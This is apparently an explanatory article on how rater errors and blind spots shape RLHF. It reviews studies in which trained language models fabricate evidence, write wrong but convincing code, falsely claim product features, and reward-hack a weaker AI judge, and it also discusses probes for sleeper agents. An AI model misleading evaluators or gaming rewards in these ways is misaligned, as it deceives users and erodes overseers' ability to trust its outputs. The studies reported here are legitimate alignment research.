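One more unit of supported claims multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.34, and one more unit of claims with irrelevant sources multiplied them by 1.31, so voters favored the two almost equally. If most voters had opened the cited pages, answers with contradictory sources should have lost votes, but the analysis found no clear sign that they did.

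The evidence is correlational, and the last three rows rest on about 800 conversations in which a language model, not a person, judged whether each source supported its claim. An answer with more cited claims may also cover more of what the user asked, and users may have voted for that coverage. A claim can also be true even if its cited source is irrelevant. Some of these citations pointed to loosely related pages or overstated what a page said. Developers therefore can't treat the votes as evidence that the sources support the claims. Miroyan and colleagues turned citations off when they tested a search model in an ordinary chat setting, so that the citations wouldn't sway the votes.

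Users' preference for longer answers depended on the question. For simple factual questions, γ for length fell to 0.156, less than half its overall value. This fits users wanting quick answers to simple questions better than it fits users rewarding length whatever the question. Separately, three expert annotators agreed with the users' choices in 68% of 100 sampled comparisons, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because only the user knew what the question was for.

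### Rating only the parts one understands

The programmers could skip a question they knew nothing about. Google's December 2024 guidance took most of that freedom from Gemini's raters. Engadget reports that under the new rules, contractors could skip a task only if a large part of the information was missing or if the content was harmful and required special consent forms. Someone without a scientific background could therefore be given a niche question about cardiology, the example in Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to pass the task to someone better qualified.

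Google answered that the change need not affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only what they understood and could still give feedback on style and format. It also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week, which tests whether answers accurately reflect the material supplied with the question.

Google's defence works if raters can judge the formatting of a cardiology answer without also forming a view of its medical content, and if the people who use the ratings keep the two separate. An experiment by Hosking and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the first condition. When raters saw texts paired with the wrong prompts, they correctly called them irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, even though the prompt doesn't change whether a statement is true and the instructions had told them to judge facts in absolute terms. Their low opinion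 of the texts seems to have affected their judgement of accuracy. Tidy headings could similarly make raters more likely to trust a dose they can't check. The reports on Gemini's raters don't test this.

Other rules can take away a means of checking. According to International Business Times, OpenAI's contractors may not use AI tools in their rating work, and reviewers treat unusually fast work as one sign that a rater has used them. The ban makes sense because a label copied from a chatbot isn't human feedback, but it also means that a rater who suspects an error outside her field can't use another model to look for it.

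But the raters on such projects aren't necessarily lay people. Bianet describes a workforce that includes laid-off corporate professionals and recent graduates with advanced degrees, and Mercor, which supplies reviewers for ChatGPT work, says it hires them for their expertise. The participants in the medical experiment may therefore poorly represent the people who now label medical answers. They are more like the ordinary users whose thumbs-up ratings companies also collect.

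### Which mistakes average out

If 40% of raters in the two-dose example know the right dose and the other 60% guess, half of the guessers will also pick it, so 70% of all raters choose it. The majority vote of 11 raters is then right about 92% of the time, and the majority vote of 101 is practically certain to be right. Guessing means the developer has to pay for more labels, but it doesn't change which answer most raters choose.

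Now suppose the wrong answer sounds surer and the 60% choose it for that reason, so only 40% of raters choose correctly. Adding raters then makes a wrong verdict more likely. A majority vote of 11 raters is right about 25% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 only about 2% of the time. The numbers are the same if the 60% ignore tone but share a false belief about the dose.

The common recommendation to use more raters per item helps against guesswork, but it doesn't correct errors that raters share, because verdicts based on tone or a common misconception are also reproducible. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations, calibrated on five sets of human ratings, in which the usual three to five raters per item were too few for reproducible comparisons between models. More than ten were generally needed.

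When raters share a false belief about a drug's dose, the reward model learns to prefer the wrong dose, but the mistake affects only comparisons that depend on that drug. A shared preference for confident answers affects comparisons on every subject. Because the correct answer is sometimes the more confident one, this preference can look like noise across a whole dataset if one measures only how often raters picked the correct answer. The reward model can still learn to favor confidence, just as it can learn to favor bullet points.

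Raters' confident mistakes do less damage when different raters make different ones. If one rater remembers a dose as higher than it is and another remembers it as lower, some of their mistakes will cancel out. A misconception becomes a serious problem when many raters share it, for instance because they all learned it from the same popular source.

It is hard to tell from average accuracy which kind of mistake people are making. In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues asked 98 people whether a doctor or an AI had written each medical answer. Participants were right 50% to 53% of the time, depending on the type of answer, which looks like guessing. Yet their confidence averaged between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5, with no significant difference between right and wrong judgments.

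An average accuracy of 50% could mean that opinion was evenly split on every answer, or that nearly everyone was right about the same half of the answers and wrong about the rest, as would happen if they all assumed that clear prose came from a doctor. More raters wouldn't help in either case, because an even split contains no information about who wrote the answer, and a shared rule produces firm majorities that are wrong half the time. Counting the verdicts on each answer would distinguish the two cases, but the confidence ratings wouldn't. A developer who kept only the labels that raters felt sure about would have gained no accuracy in this experiment.

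*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) suggests that much disagreement between raters is unstable. In the study, 33 computer science students labeled 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset, with two students per pair. Each student judged the pairs twice, once by choosing between the two answers and once by scoring each answer separately. When choosing directly, two students gave the same verdict (A, B or neither) 59% of the time. A single student's verdicts in the two formats matched 60% of the time, hardly more often than two students agreed with each other. Most pairs that sharply divided students in one format did not do so in the other.

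If the students had held firm but opposing views, they should have disagreed on the same pairs both times. Some of this disagreement may therefore average out over more labels. The pattern is slightly different for outright reversals. A student switched from one answer to the other in 12% of cases, while two students chose opposite answers in 19%. The change of format may also have changed what the students were judging, which is how Dsouza and Kovatchev interpret their results. They didn't measure whether the labels were correct.

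## Does training on such labels make wrong answers more convincing?

When raters notice some qualities of an answer and miss others, training mainly improves the ones they notice. Its effect on the others depends on how they are related to the ones raters notice.

### How selection amplifies a blind spot

In this constructed example, each answer has a visible quality V, such as clarity, and a hidden quality H, such as accuracy, which few raters check. Across the answers that a language model might write to one prompt, V and H each follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is ρ. The reward counts visible quality in full and hidden quality only in part:

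R = V + wH

A developer has the model write 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The best of 16 normal draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The expected hidden quality of the chosen answer is therefore 1.77 times the correlation between H and R:

1.77(ρ + w) / √(1 + w² + 2wρ)

In the table, w = 0.2, and an answer counts as wrong if its hidden quality is below average. A rater is assumed to accept an answer if its visible quality is above average.

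| Effect of keeping the best of 16 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in visible quality | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Change in hidden quality | +0.35 | −0.18 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 50% → 36% | 50% → 57% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 50% → nearly 100% | 60% → nearly 100% |

When ρ = 0, selection improves accuracy a little because the reward gives accuracy some weight. When ρ = −0.3, the answers that look best tend to be less accurate, and this effect outweighs the small reward for accuracy. Hidden quality falls whenever ρ is below −w, and it falls further with more candidates. The drop is about 0.24 when the developer picks the best of 64.

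Reinforcement learning shifts hidden quality in the same direction as picking the best of 16, though the two methods differ. In the ideal solution described earlier, where an answer's odds grow with e^(kR), the shift is k(ρ + w).

The sign of ρ probably differs between features. It looks negative for tone, because the cautious texts in Hosking and colleagues' experiment had fewer factual errors but seemed less accurate to raters. It may well be positive for clarity, because a model that can answer a question correctly can often explain the answer more clearly.

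Training can make wrong answers more convincing without making answers less accurate. In the first column, accuracy improves, but the remaining errors become much harder to spot. The theorem on deceptive inflation doesn't show whether training lowers accuracy or makes errors more convincing, because it compares the trained policy with the best possible policy rather than with the policy before training.

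### Random errors and surface features

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu trained the models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in 0% to 50% of pairs, picked at random. The reward margin is the average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers. It halved at 16.3% wrong labels for a model with 86 million parameters and at 32.6% for one with two billion.

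Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it ranks a pair correctly, but accuracy was a poor warning sign. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered it by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model's accuracy was still above 61% when 30% of the labels were wrong, and it fell to chance only at 50%, when the labels contained no information.

Random swaps shrink majorities without reversing them. If 80 of 100 raters choose answer A, randomly swapping 30% of the labels leaves about 62 for A. The log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.49, but A stays ahead, so a test that checks only which answer ranks higher would not detect the change.

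The weaker signal did affect the choice of answers. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 answers, selected the one each damaged reward model scored highest, and scored it again with the reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels swapped, the selected answers scored no better than randomly picked ones. But the damaged model's own scores for the selected answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew, and its scores became more closely related to answer length.

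Which labels were wrong also mattered. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact.

These thresholds don't carry over directly to uninformed raters. Someone who guesses gets half of the labels right, so swapping 16.3% of the labels is equivalent to guessing about a third of them. Raters who choose the better-looking answer also mislabel some pairs, but they do so consistently, so the reward margin need not shrink and may even grow. If the test labels come from similar raters, the reward model will also predict them well. Wu's reference model learned from the original HH-RLHF labels, so the experiment could not reveal a mistake that those labels share.

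Wu also tested whether raters would notice a changed label. Fifty online participants chose between pairs of answers and then justified each choice in writing. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and some praised the answer they had rejected. Written justifications, such as those that raters on the ChatGPT project provide, are therefore weak evidence of why someone chose an answer. The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were wrong.

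Even when the labels are right, a reward model can exaggerate small tendencies in them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature became stronger while the rest stayed much the same. They then compared four reward models' preferences with the majority verdict of three people on 100 pairs of answers per feature.

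For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Across all five features, answers that showed a feature more strongly tended to get slightly fewer human votes (an average correlation of −0.12) but higher preference from a reward model (+0.36). Raters had shown only a mild preference for jargon in the training data, choosing the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

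The reward models' strong preference for lists, by contrast, roughly matched what people preferred in the new test. In the training data, raters had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time. The models had learned people's preference fairly accurately, whether or not it was a good reason to choose an answer.

A policy that exploits an exaggerated liking for jargon will produce answers that people can recognise as bad. A developer could discover this by showing the answers to new raters. This check fails if the new raters miss the same errors as the original raters.

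Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by adding pairs in which the rejected answer had one of the five flaws. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, although disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery, apparently because the correction went too far. The method requires someone to name the flaw in advance, so it is difficult to apply to errors that nobody has noticed.

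### When the policy knows more than the rater

Experiments with a shopping assistant test the effect of missing information more directly. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made without regard for whether they are true. It studied small language models from an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), that had been trained to advise customers.

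Only the assistant could see a table of each product's features. A customer might ask for a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant would recommend one of three. The preference labels came from a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, which played the customer and compared two conversations without seeing the table.

The researchers then varied the table's information on whether the cheapest product had the requested feature. They recorded how often the assistant, a version of Llama-3-8B, claimed that the product had the feature.

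| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training increased false claims even when the assistant had the correct information. The odds of a claim that the table contradicted rose about 16-fold, and the odds of an unsupported claim when the information was missing rose about 21-fold.

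The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the features and used its answer probabilities as a rough measure of its beliefs. By this measure, training weakened the link between the model's beliefs and its claims much more than it reduced the accuracy of those beliefs. This result doesn't show that the model planned to mislead anyone.

In the experiments for *RLHS*, the labels rewarded the wrong thing because a simulated customer rated each conversation before finding out what she had bought. Her satisfaction rose during training while her actual benefit fell below zero, meaning she would have been better off buying nothing. When the researchers let her see the result of her purchase before choosing between conversations, her benefit rose throughout training. The task and the assistant's information stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the rater's missing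 information caused the harm.

But the rater was a language model. Real people took part in a later user study, where the version trained with known outcomes left them better off and more satisfied, but their judgments weren't used to train it. Real customers might also have been more suspicious of an assistant that praised everything.

The shopping task was also close to a worst case, since the customer couldn't check anything and the cheapest product was the most tempting. On a broader set of 2,400 advice scenarios, the same training made each of four kinds of misleading language 8 to 10 percentage points more common, compared with 27 to 58 points in the shopping task. A language model did the counting, and human raters agreed only weakly with one another about what was misleading.

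### The experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models mislead real people after ordinary training, without a prompt or reward designed to encourage deception. They used two tasks with answers they could check.

In the first, Llama-2-7B answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset by choosing one of two options and writing an argument for its choice. In the second, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a collection of programming challenges. Each problem came with 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

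The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments about such passages, and once with a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human labels to train a reward model. People in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests in the collection. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

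After the model was trained, 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions, many of them teachers, writers or students, judged the answers about passages. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. The evaluators had 3 minutes per answer and 10 minutes per program, and they could run the code on their own test cases. They earned more money for correct judgments. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and none of them saw the same question twice.

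Accuracy barely changed, but people approved the outputs more often. The false positive rates below cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | False positive rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
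| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After RLHF with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They had done poorly even before RLHF. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which is too long to read carefully in three minutes.

The evaluators seem to have tried as hard on outputs written after RLHF as on earlier ones. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, against 540). Error rates rose for most evaluators (71% and 76% in the two question-answering comparisons, and 90% in programming), so a few gullible people don't explain the result. The programming result is less certain because it rests on ten people and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

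Wen and colleagues also compared the question-answering model's outputs before and after RLHF. Both versions invented quotations, but the earlier version's were often irrelevant, and it sometimes argued for one option before choosing the other. After RLHF, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence fitted the chosen answer. In one case, it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

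The incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one pair of wrong programs, the earlier version passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The later version passed only 26.8% of the official tests but all of the evaluator's.

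In a control run that used true correctness as the reward, accuracy improved and the false positive rate rose much less than in the main experiment. For question answering, this control also removed any reward for a persuasive argument, so the model's explanations stayed unconvincing and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. The programming control is a cleaner comparison because both rewards came from running tests and differed mainly in how many tests a program had to pass.

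Only the evaluators at the end had time limits. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit and were told to do their best. So although the experiment shows that the finished model can mislead hurried people, it doesn't show that hurried labels produced that model.

### What the critics found in the code

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the published code, which they had meant to build on. They accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback, but they dispute how much this experiment shows about ordinary training on paid raters' judgments.

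Their first objection is that the reward models for question answering did not receive the story during training. They received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

The policy didn't see the full text either, because the code cut off its input after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one was enough to identify the right answer. GPT-4o judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable from the shortened text. This is a model's estimate, though GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when it had the full text. A policy that got every answerable question right and guessed the rest would score only 56–57%.

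When the critics reran the original training, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the paper. But each trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model in the published code already chose B for 88.5% of questions. Since the model seldom saw enough of the story to answer correctly, it could raise its reward only by arguing better for whichever answer it had picked.

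The critics then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup, although a training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%. Reward and accuracy rose together in this run.

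Another run kept the new model and the reasoning step but again removed most of the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell in the original setup. The critics did not test the new model and the reasoning step separately.

In the programming experiment, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The critics suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder for people to read. They did not repeat the experiment without these limits.

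### Does a missing story imitate a hurried rater?

The original authors replied that the story was missing by design. They argued that a reward model without the article represents a person with too little time to check every answer against a long text. They added that RLHF software commonly cuts off long inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for the reward model, because real raters sometimes lack the source too, as ChatGPT's users do when they rate answers based on web pages. But the task-specific labels came from people who were not hurried. According to the critics, those people also lacked the whole story but had other information to judge by, which the reward model did not receive.

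The argument for withholding the story is much weaker for the policy, because a rater's lack of time is no reason to hide the story from the model that has to answer. A chatbot that summarises a report usually has the report, so it could earn approval by being right. Access to the story seems to matter a great deal, since accuracy improved in the repaired run once the policy could read it.

The critics also say that the paper never mentioned these choices. This is not entirely fair about the reward model, because an appendix table lists its inputs and the story is not among them. But the table also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so a reader could easily have taken the omission for the reward model as shorthand.

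### What the repaired run did not measure

The repaired run had no human evaluators, so nobody knows whether its wrong answers had become more convincing. The constructed example shows that the false positive rate can rise even as accuracy improves. After the repairs, 28% of answers were still wrong, and a reward model that gave good arguments higher scores may have made those answers more persuasive.

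If the false positive rate had risen as it did in the original experiment with the general reward, from 46.7% to 70.2%, users would still have accepted fewer wrong answers overall. Before training, 51% of answers were wrong, so people would have accepted wrong answers to about 24% of all questions. After training, the figure would have been about 20%, even though each wrong answer was more likely to convince them. This calculation combines two different experiments and only illustrates how both effects could occur together.

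The critics' additional run leaves a similar question open. They define reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy, and they didn't find it in that run. But the reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance, as one would also expect if the policy had mainly learned to argue better. Only human evaluators could determine whether it had.

People in the original experiment did accept more wrong outputs after RLHF, and the critics don't dispute this. For question answering, the result now supports a narrower conclusion, that when a policy can't find the right answer and the reward can't check it, training makes the policy better at persuading hurried readers. The result provides little evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect or how large it is.

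The programming result is stronger. The policy usually had the full problem, and a correct program would also have earned the reward. Training on all the tests had a much smaller side effect than training on the two easiest. If both runs used the same length limits, those limits alone can't explain the difference. Even the critics would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of this result. Still, the evidence comes from ten evaluators, and from a reward that the researchers built to resemble human checking rather than learned from preference labels.

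### Later evidence with an AI judge

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with human evaluators. The closest later result uses an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They knew the correct answers but didn't give them to the judge.

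The policy got 77% of new problems right when trained directly on the correct answers. When trained on the judge's verdicts instead, it peaked at about 73% and then got worse, even though its reward kept rising. Over the same period, the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the policy was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Averaging eight of the judge's verdicts for each reward didn't prevent this.

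The result answers one of the critics' objections, since the policy could have earned its reward by solving the problems. It also suggests that the amount of training matters, because training on the judge's verdicts improved the policy at first and harmed it later. A developer without the correct answers would have seen only the rising reward. Kenton and colleagues found that the judge stayed reliable for longer when a second player criticised each solution. The judge could read every solution in full, so its problem was closer to a lack of expertise than a lack of information. Human raters might not fail in the same way, since they may notice tricks that a small language model misses and miss others that it catches.

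### Unintended and induced misleading behaviour

Wen and colleagues distinguish misleading behaviour that researchers induce on purpose from misleading behaviour that nobody intended. Their examples of the first kind include a model prompted to deceive people and "sleeper agents", which researchers trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears. They classed the behaviour in their own experiment as unintended because they had not designed its prompts, data or rewards to produce deception.

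To see whether the distinction matters in practice, they tried a method for catching sleeper agents. It trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations. On sleeper agents, the probe scored 99.3% at separating good behaviour from bad, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. On the models from their own experiment, it did little better than guessing, even after they tuned it.

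They concluded that unintended misleading behaviour may differ in kind from a sleeper agent's. A sleeper agent switches between two learned behaviours, so its activations are likely to differ when the trigger appears. A simpler explanation for the failed probe is that a policy that has only learned to write plausible programs may have nothing inside it that marks a particular program as wrong. Alternatively, the probe may have looked for the wrong signal. The shopping assistant may be a better subject for such a test, because its answers to multiple-choice questions still reflected the facts when its claims did not.

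The critics argue that flaws in the question-answering setup make the experiment one of the induced cases. The researchers who ran it replied that intention is a matter of degree, and they stood by their description. They are probably right about their own intentions, since nothing suggests that they set out to train a deceptive model. But a training setup made in good faith can still be unlike anything a careful developer would use, and its resemblance to real practice matters more than the intention behind it for judging the risk in real products.

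Training for persuasion falls between the two categories. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes language models that were rewarded only for changing the beliefs of people or other recipients. Misaligned behaviour increased substantially because the reward favoured whatever shifted beliefs most, whether the method was honest or not. Some of the resulting fabrications came from deception and others from hallucination, where a model states something false without representing it as false. A person or reward model that sees only the message can't tell which it was.

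## Do more time, better tools or expert raters improve the labels?

More time helps only if raters use it to find what they were missing. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors looked for bugs in short programs written by ChatGPT. They came from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, and they could run it and look things up. ChatGPT, when prompted to review the code, still caught more of the bugs that other contractors had planted.

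McAleese and colleagues say the contractors missed bugs mainly because they wrote short reviews, but also because they sometimes didn't know the Python libraries and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. A longer deadline wouldn't supply the missing knowledge, and someone who lists few problems after 50 minutes may not list many more after 100. But the experiment didn't vary the time, so it can't show how much worse a five-minute review would have been.

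### Running the code

Some raters see a program but never test it. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a website that runs the code for them in an isolated environment. Two anonymous models answer a user's request, and the user can click through both results, edit the code and vote. The site shows nothing until both programs have finished, so that users don't favour the faster model. It collected over 14,000 conversations in five months, and the researchers kept 4,731 votes from longer conversations in which code had run.

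The project doesn't show how much execution changes human labels, because nobody voted on the same programs without running them. Zhuo and colleagues asked 15 AI judges to predict the human votes (A, B or tie), first from the code alone and then with logs and screenshots added. Thirteen judges improved and two got worse. The table shows how often four of them matched the human vote.

| AI judge | Code only | Code and results |
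|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

The human voters had watched the programs run, so a judge that receives the results has more of the information the voters had. The judge's higher agreement with them suggests that seeing a program run changes people's verdicts, but it doesn't establish that the verdicts are right.

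In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had AI annotators choose between a correct and an incorrect program for each of 310 hard programming problems. Without tools, the annotators chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, depending on the setup. GPT-4 had written all the incorrect programs, and the researchers suspect the annotators, also GPT models, preferred its style. When the annotators could run code, accuracy rose from 38% to 72% in one setup and from 31% to 71% in another.

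However, the same tool lowered accuracy by up to 9% on simple programs. The stronger annotators were already right more than 97% of the time, and Findeis and colleagues think running the code may have added noise.

Running a program also shows only what it does with the inputs someone tries. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run code too, but they still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs the model wrote after RLHF.

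### Looking up facts

Web search helps a rater who can understand a claim but doesn't know whether it is true. Findeis and colleagues tested search on pairs of long answers, with factual errors planted in one answer of each pair. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the more accurate answer 63% of the time without search and 81% with it. A more detailed prompt, which asked GPT-4o to write its own answer first, achieved much of this improvement without search, reaching 78%, and adding search raised accuracy only to 80%.

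The best evidence on human raters comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), in which online workers judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker that searched the web matched the reference labels for 1,918 sentences 87.7% of the time. Individual workers without help matched them 75.1% of the time, and majority votes 80.6%.

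People did better than the AI on the 280 sentences about which it was least confident. The researchers showed separate groups of workers different parts of the AI's output for these sentences. Only showing the search results and quotations from sources, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved average accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%.

The AI's verdict was persuasive whether or not it was right. Workers who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right up to 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided workers. They did significantly worse than unaided workers when the AI was wrong. Workers who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right, and did no worse than unaided workers when it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5%).

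Jain and colleagues then combined AI and human raters, accepting the AI's verdict when it was confident and otherwise taking a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence. Accuracy on the full set reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. However, some of the apparent benefit of the evidence may have come from practice, because the people with evidence took part later and the pool of workers was improving. Unaided workers were right 82.7% of the time in a final round, up from 75.1% in the first. In that final round, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

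Workers improved more between rounds than they did with any form of assistance, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The better workers may have been more likely to return. Workers may also have taken more care, since their pace fell from about 25 ratings an hour in the first round to about 13 in the last, averaged over groups with and without help.

Sending people only the sentences on which the AI is unsure also leaves its confident mistakes in place. The reported figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it handled without human raters, so extra effort by the raters could not correct those mistakes.

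### Critiques written by a model

A critique can point a rater to a problem she wouldn't have looked for. McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques. Over several months of data collection, contractors planted subtle bugs in model-written code and then ranked several critiques of it. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could tell which critiques had found them.

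Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring ChatGPT errors. Contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique wrote much more comprehensive reviews than those who worked alone.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer using the critique and substantially lowered its rating in 24% of cases. Second raters without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This suggests that first raters had missed real problems in many answers. But the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and the critiques may have persuaded some reviewers to mark down good answers, so the comparison doesn't measure how many errors the critic found.

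CriticGPT also reported nonexistent or trivial bugs much more often than people did. People working with the critic reported fewer of these than it did alone, but more than people working without it. Contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added new ones, so they may be better at removing its false alarms than at finding bugs it missed. If so, the labels would not reflect those missed bugs.

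If every rater uses the same critic, their mistakes are no longer independent. As in the two-dose example, a majority of 11 raters who are each right 70% of the time is right about 92% of the time if their mistakes are independent. If all 11 instead defer to a critic that is right 80% of the time, each rater becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 80% of the time because they all make the same mistakes. If the critic consistently misses one kind of flaw, the reward model can learn to ignore that flaw too.

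*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns of this risk, noting that raters "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, workers who saw the AI's verdict didn't always defer to it, but they did so often enough that their accuracy fell when it was wrong. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites research on data annotation and coding where seeing AI output changed what people produced, and raises the question of whether reviewers would catch an AI's errors or repeat them.

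In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique. Their scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6 were closer together than the original reviewers' scores of 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have anchored their scores or drawn their attention to the same real strengths and weaknesses, but four ratings of one paper aren't enough to tell which.

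The objection that assistants have blind spots too is therefore sound, but it applies more to verdicts than to evidence. Raters can judge a quotation from a source or the output of a program for themselves, whereas a verdict makes it easy to defer. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, showing people two opposing AI arguments also seemed to prevent over-reliance, but it didn't make them more accurate, perhaps because they ignored both.

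None of these studies trained a language model on the assisted labels. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs would produce a better policy, though they acknowledge that a critic could remove some human biases but add new, consistent ones that make training worse.

### Judging after the outcome

Sometimes no document or test available when the rater chooses can show which answer is better, because an answer's value depends on what happens when someone acts on it. The customers in the shopping experiments had this problem, so for *RLHS* Liang and colleagues showed the evaluator a simulated purchase and its result before she chose between two conversations.

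Even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to mislead. If the simulator isn't given the assistant's claims about the product, those claims can't make the simulated product better. They can still affect whether the customer buys it, and a bad purchase then counts against the assistant.

Liang and colleagues tested the trained assistants with 200 online participants, half of whom talked to each version. Participants had to find a product with a required feature. They rated the service before and after learning whether they had succeeded, and could then return what they had bought. In the table, satisfaction ranges from 1 to 5. Benefit is −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

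| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, people's initial satisfaction was not significantly related to how much they benefited.

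The difference also appeared outside shopping, although both methods used only shopping conversations for training. On tests of whether a model invents facts, where higher scores are better, the original model averaged 0.44. The average was 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with simulated outcomes.

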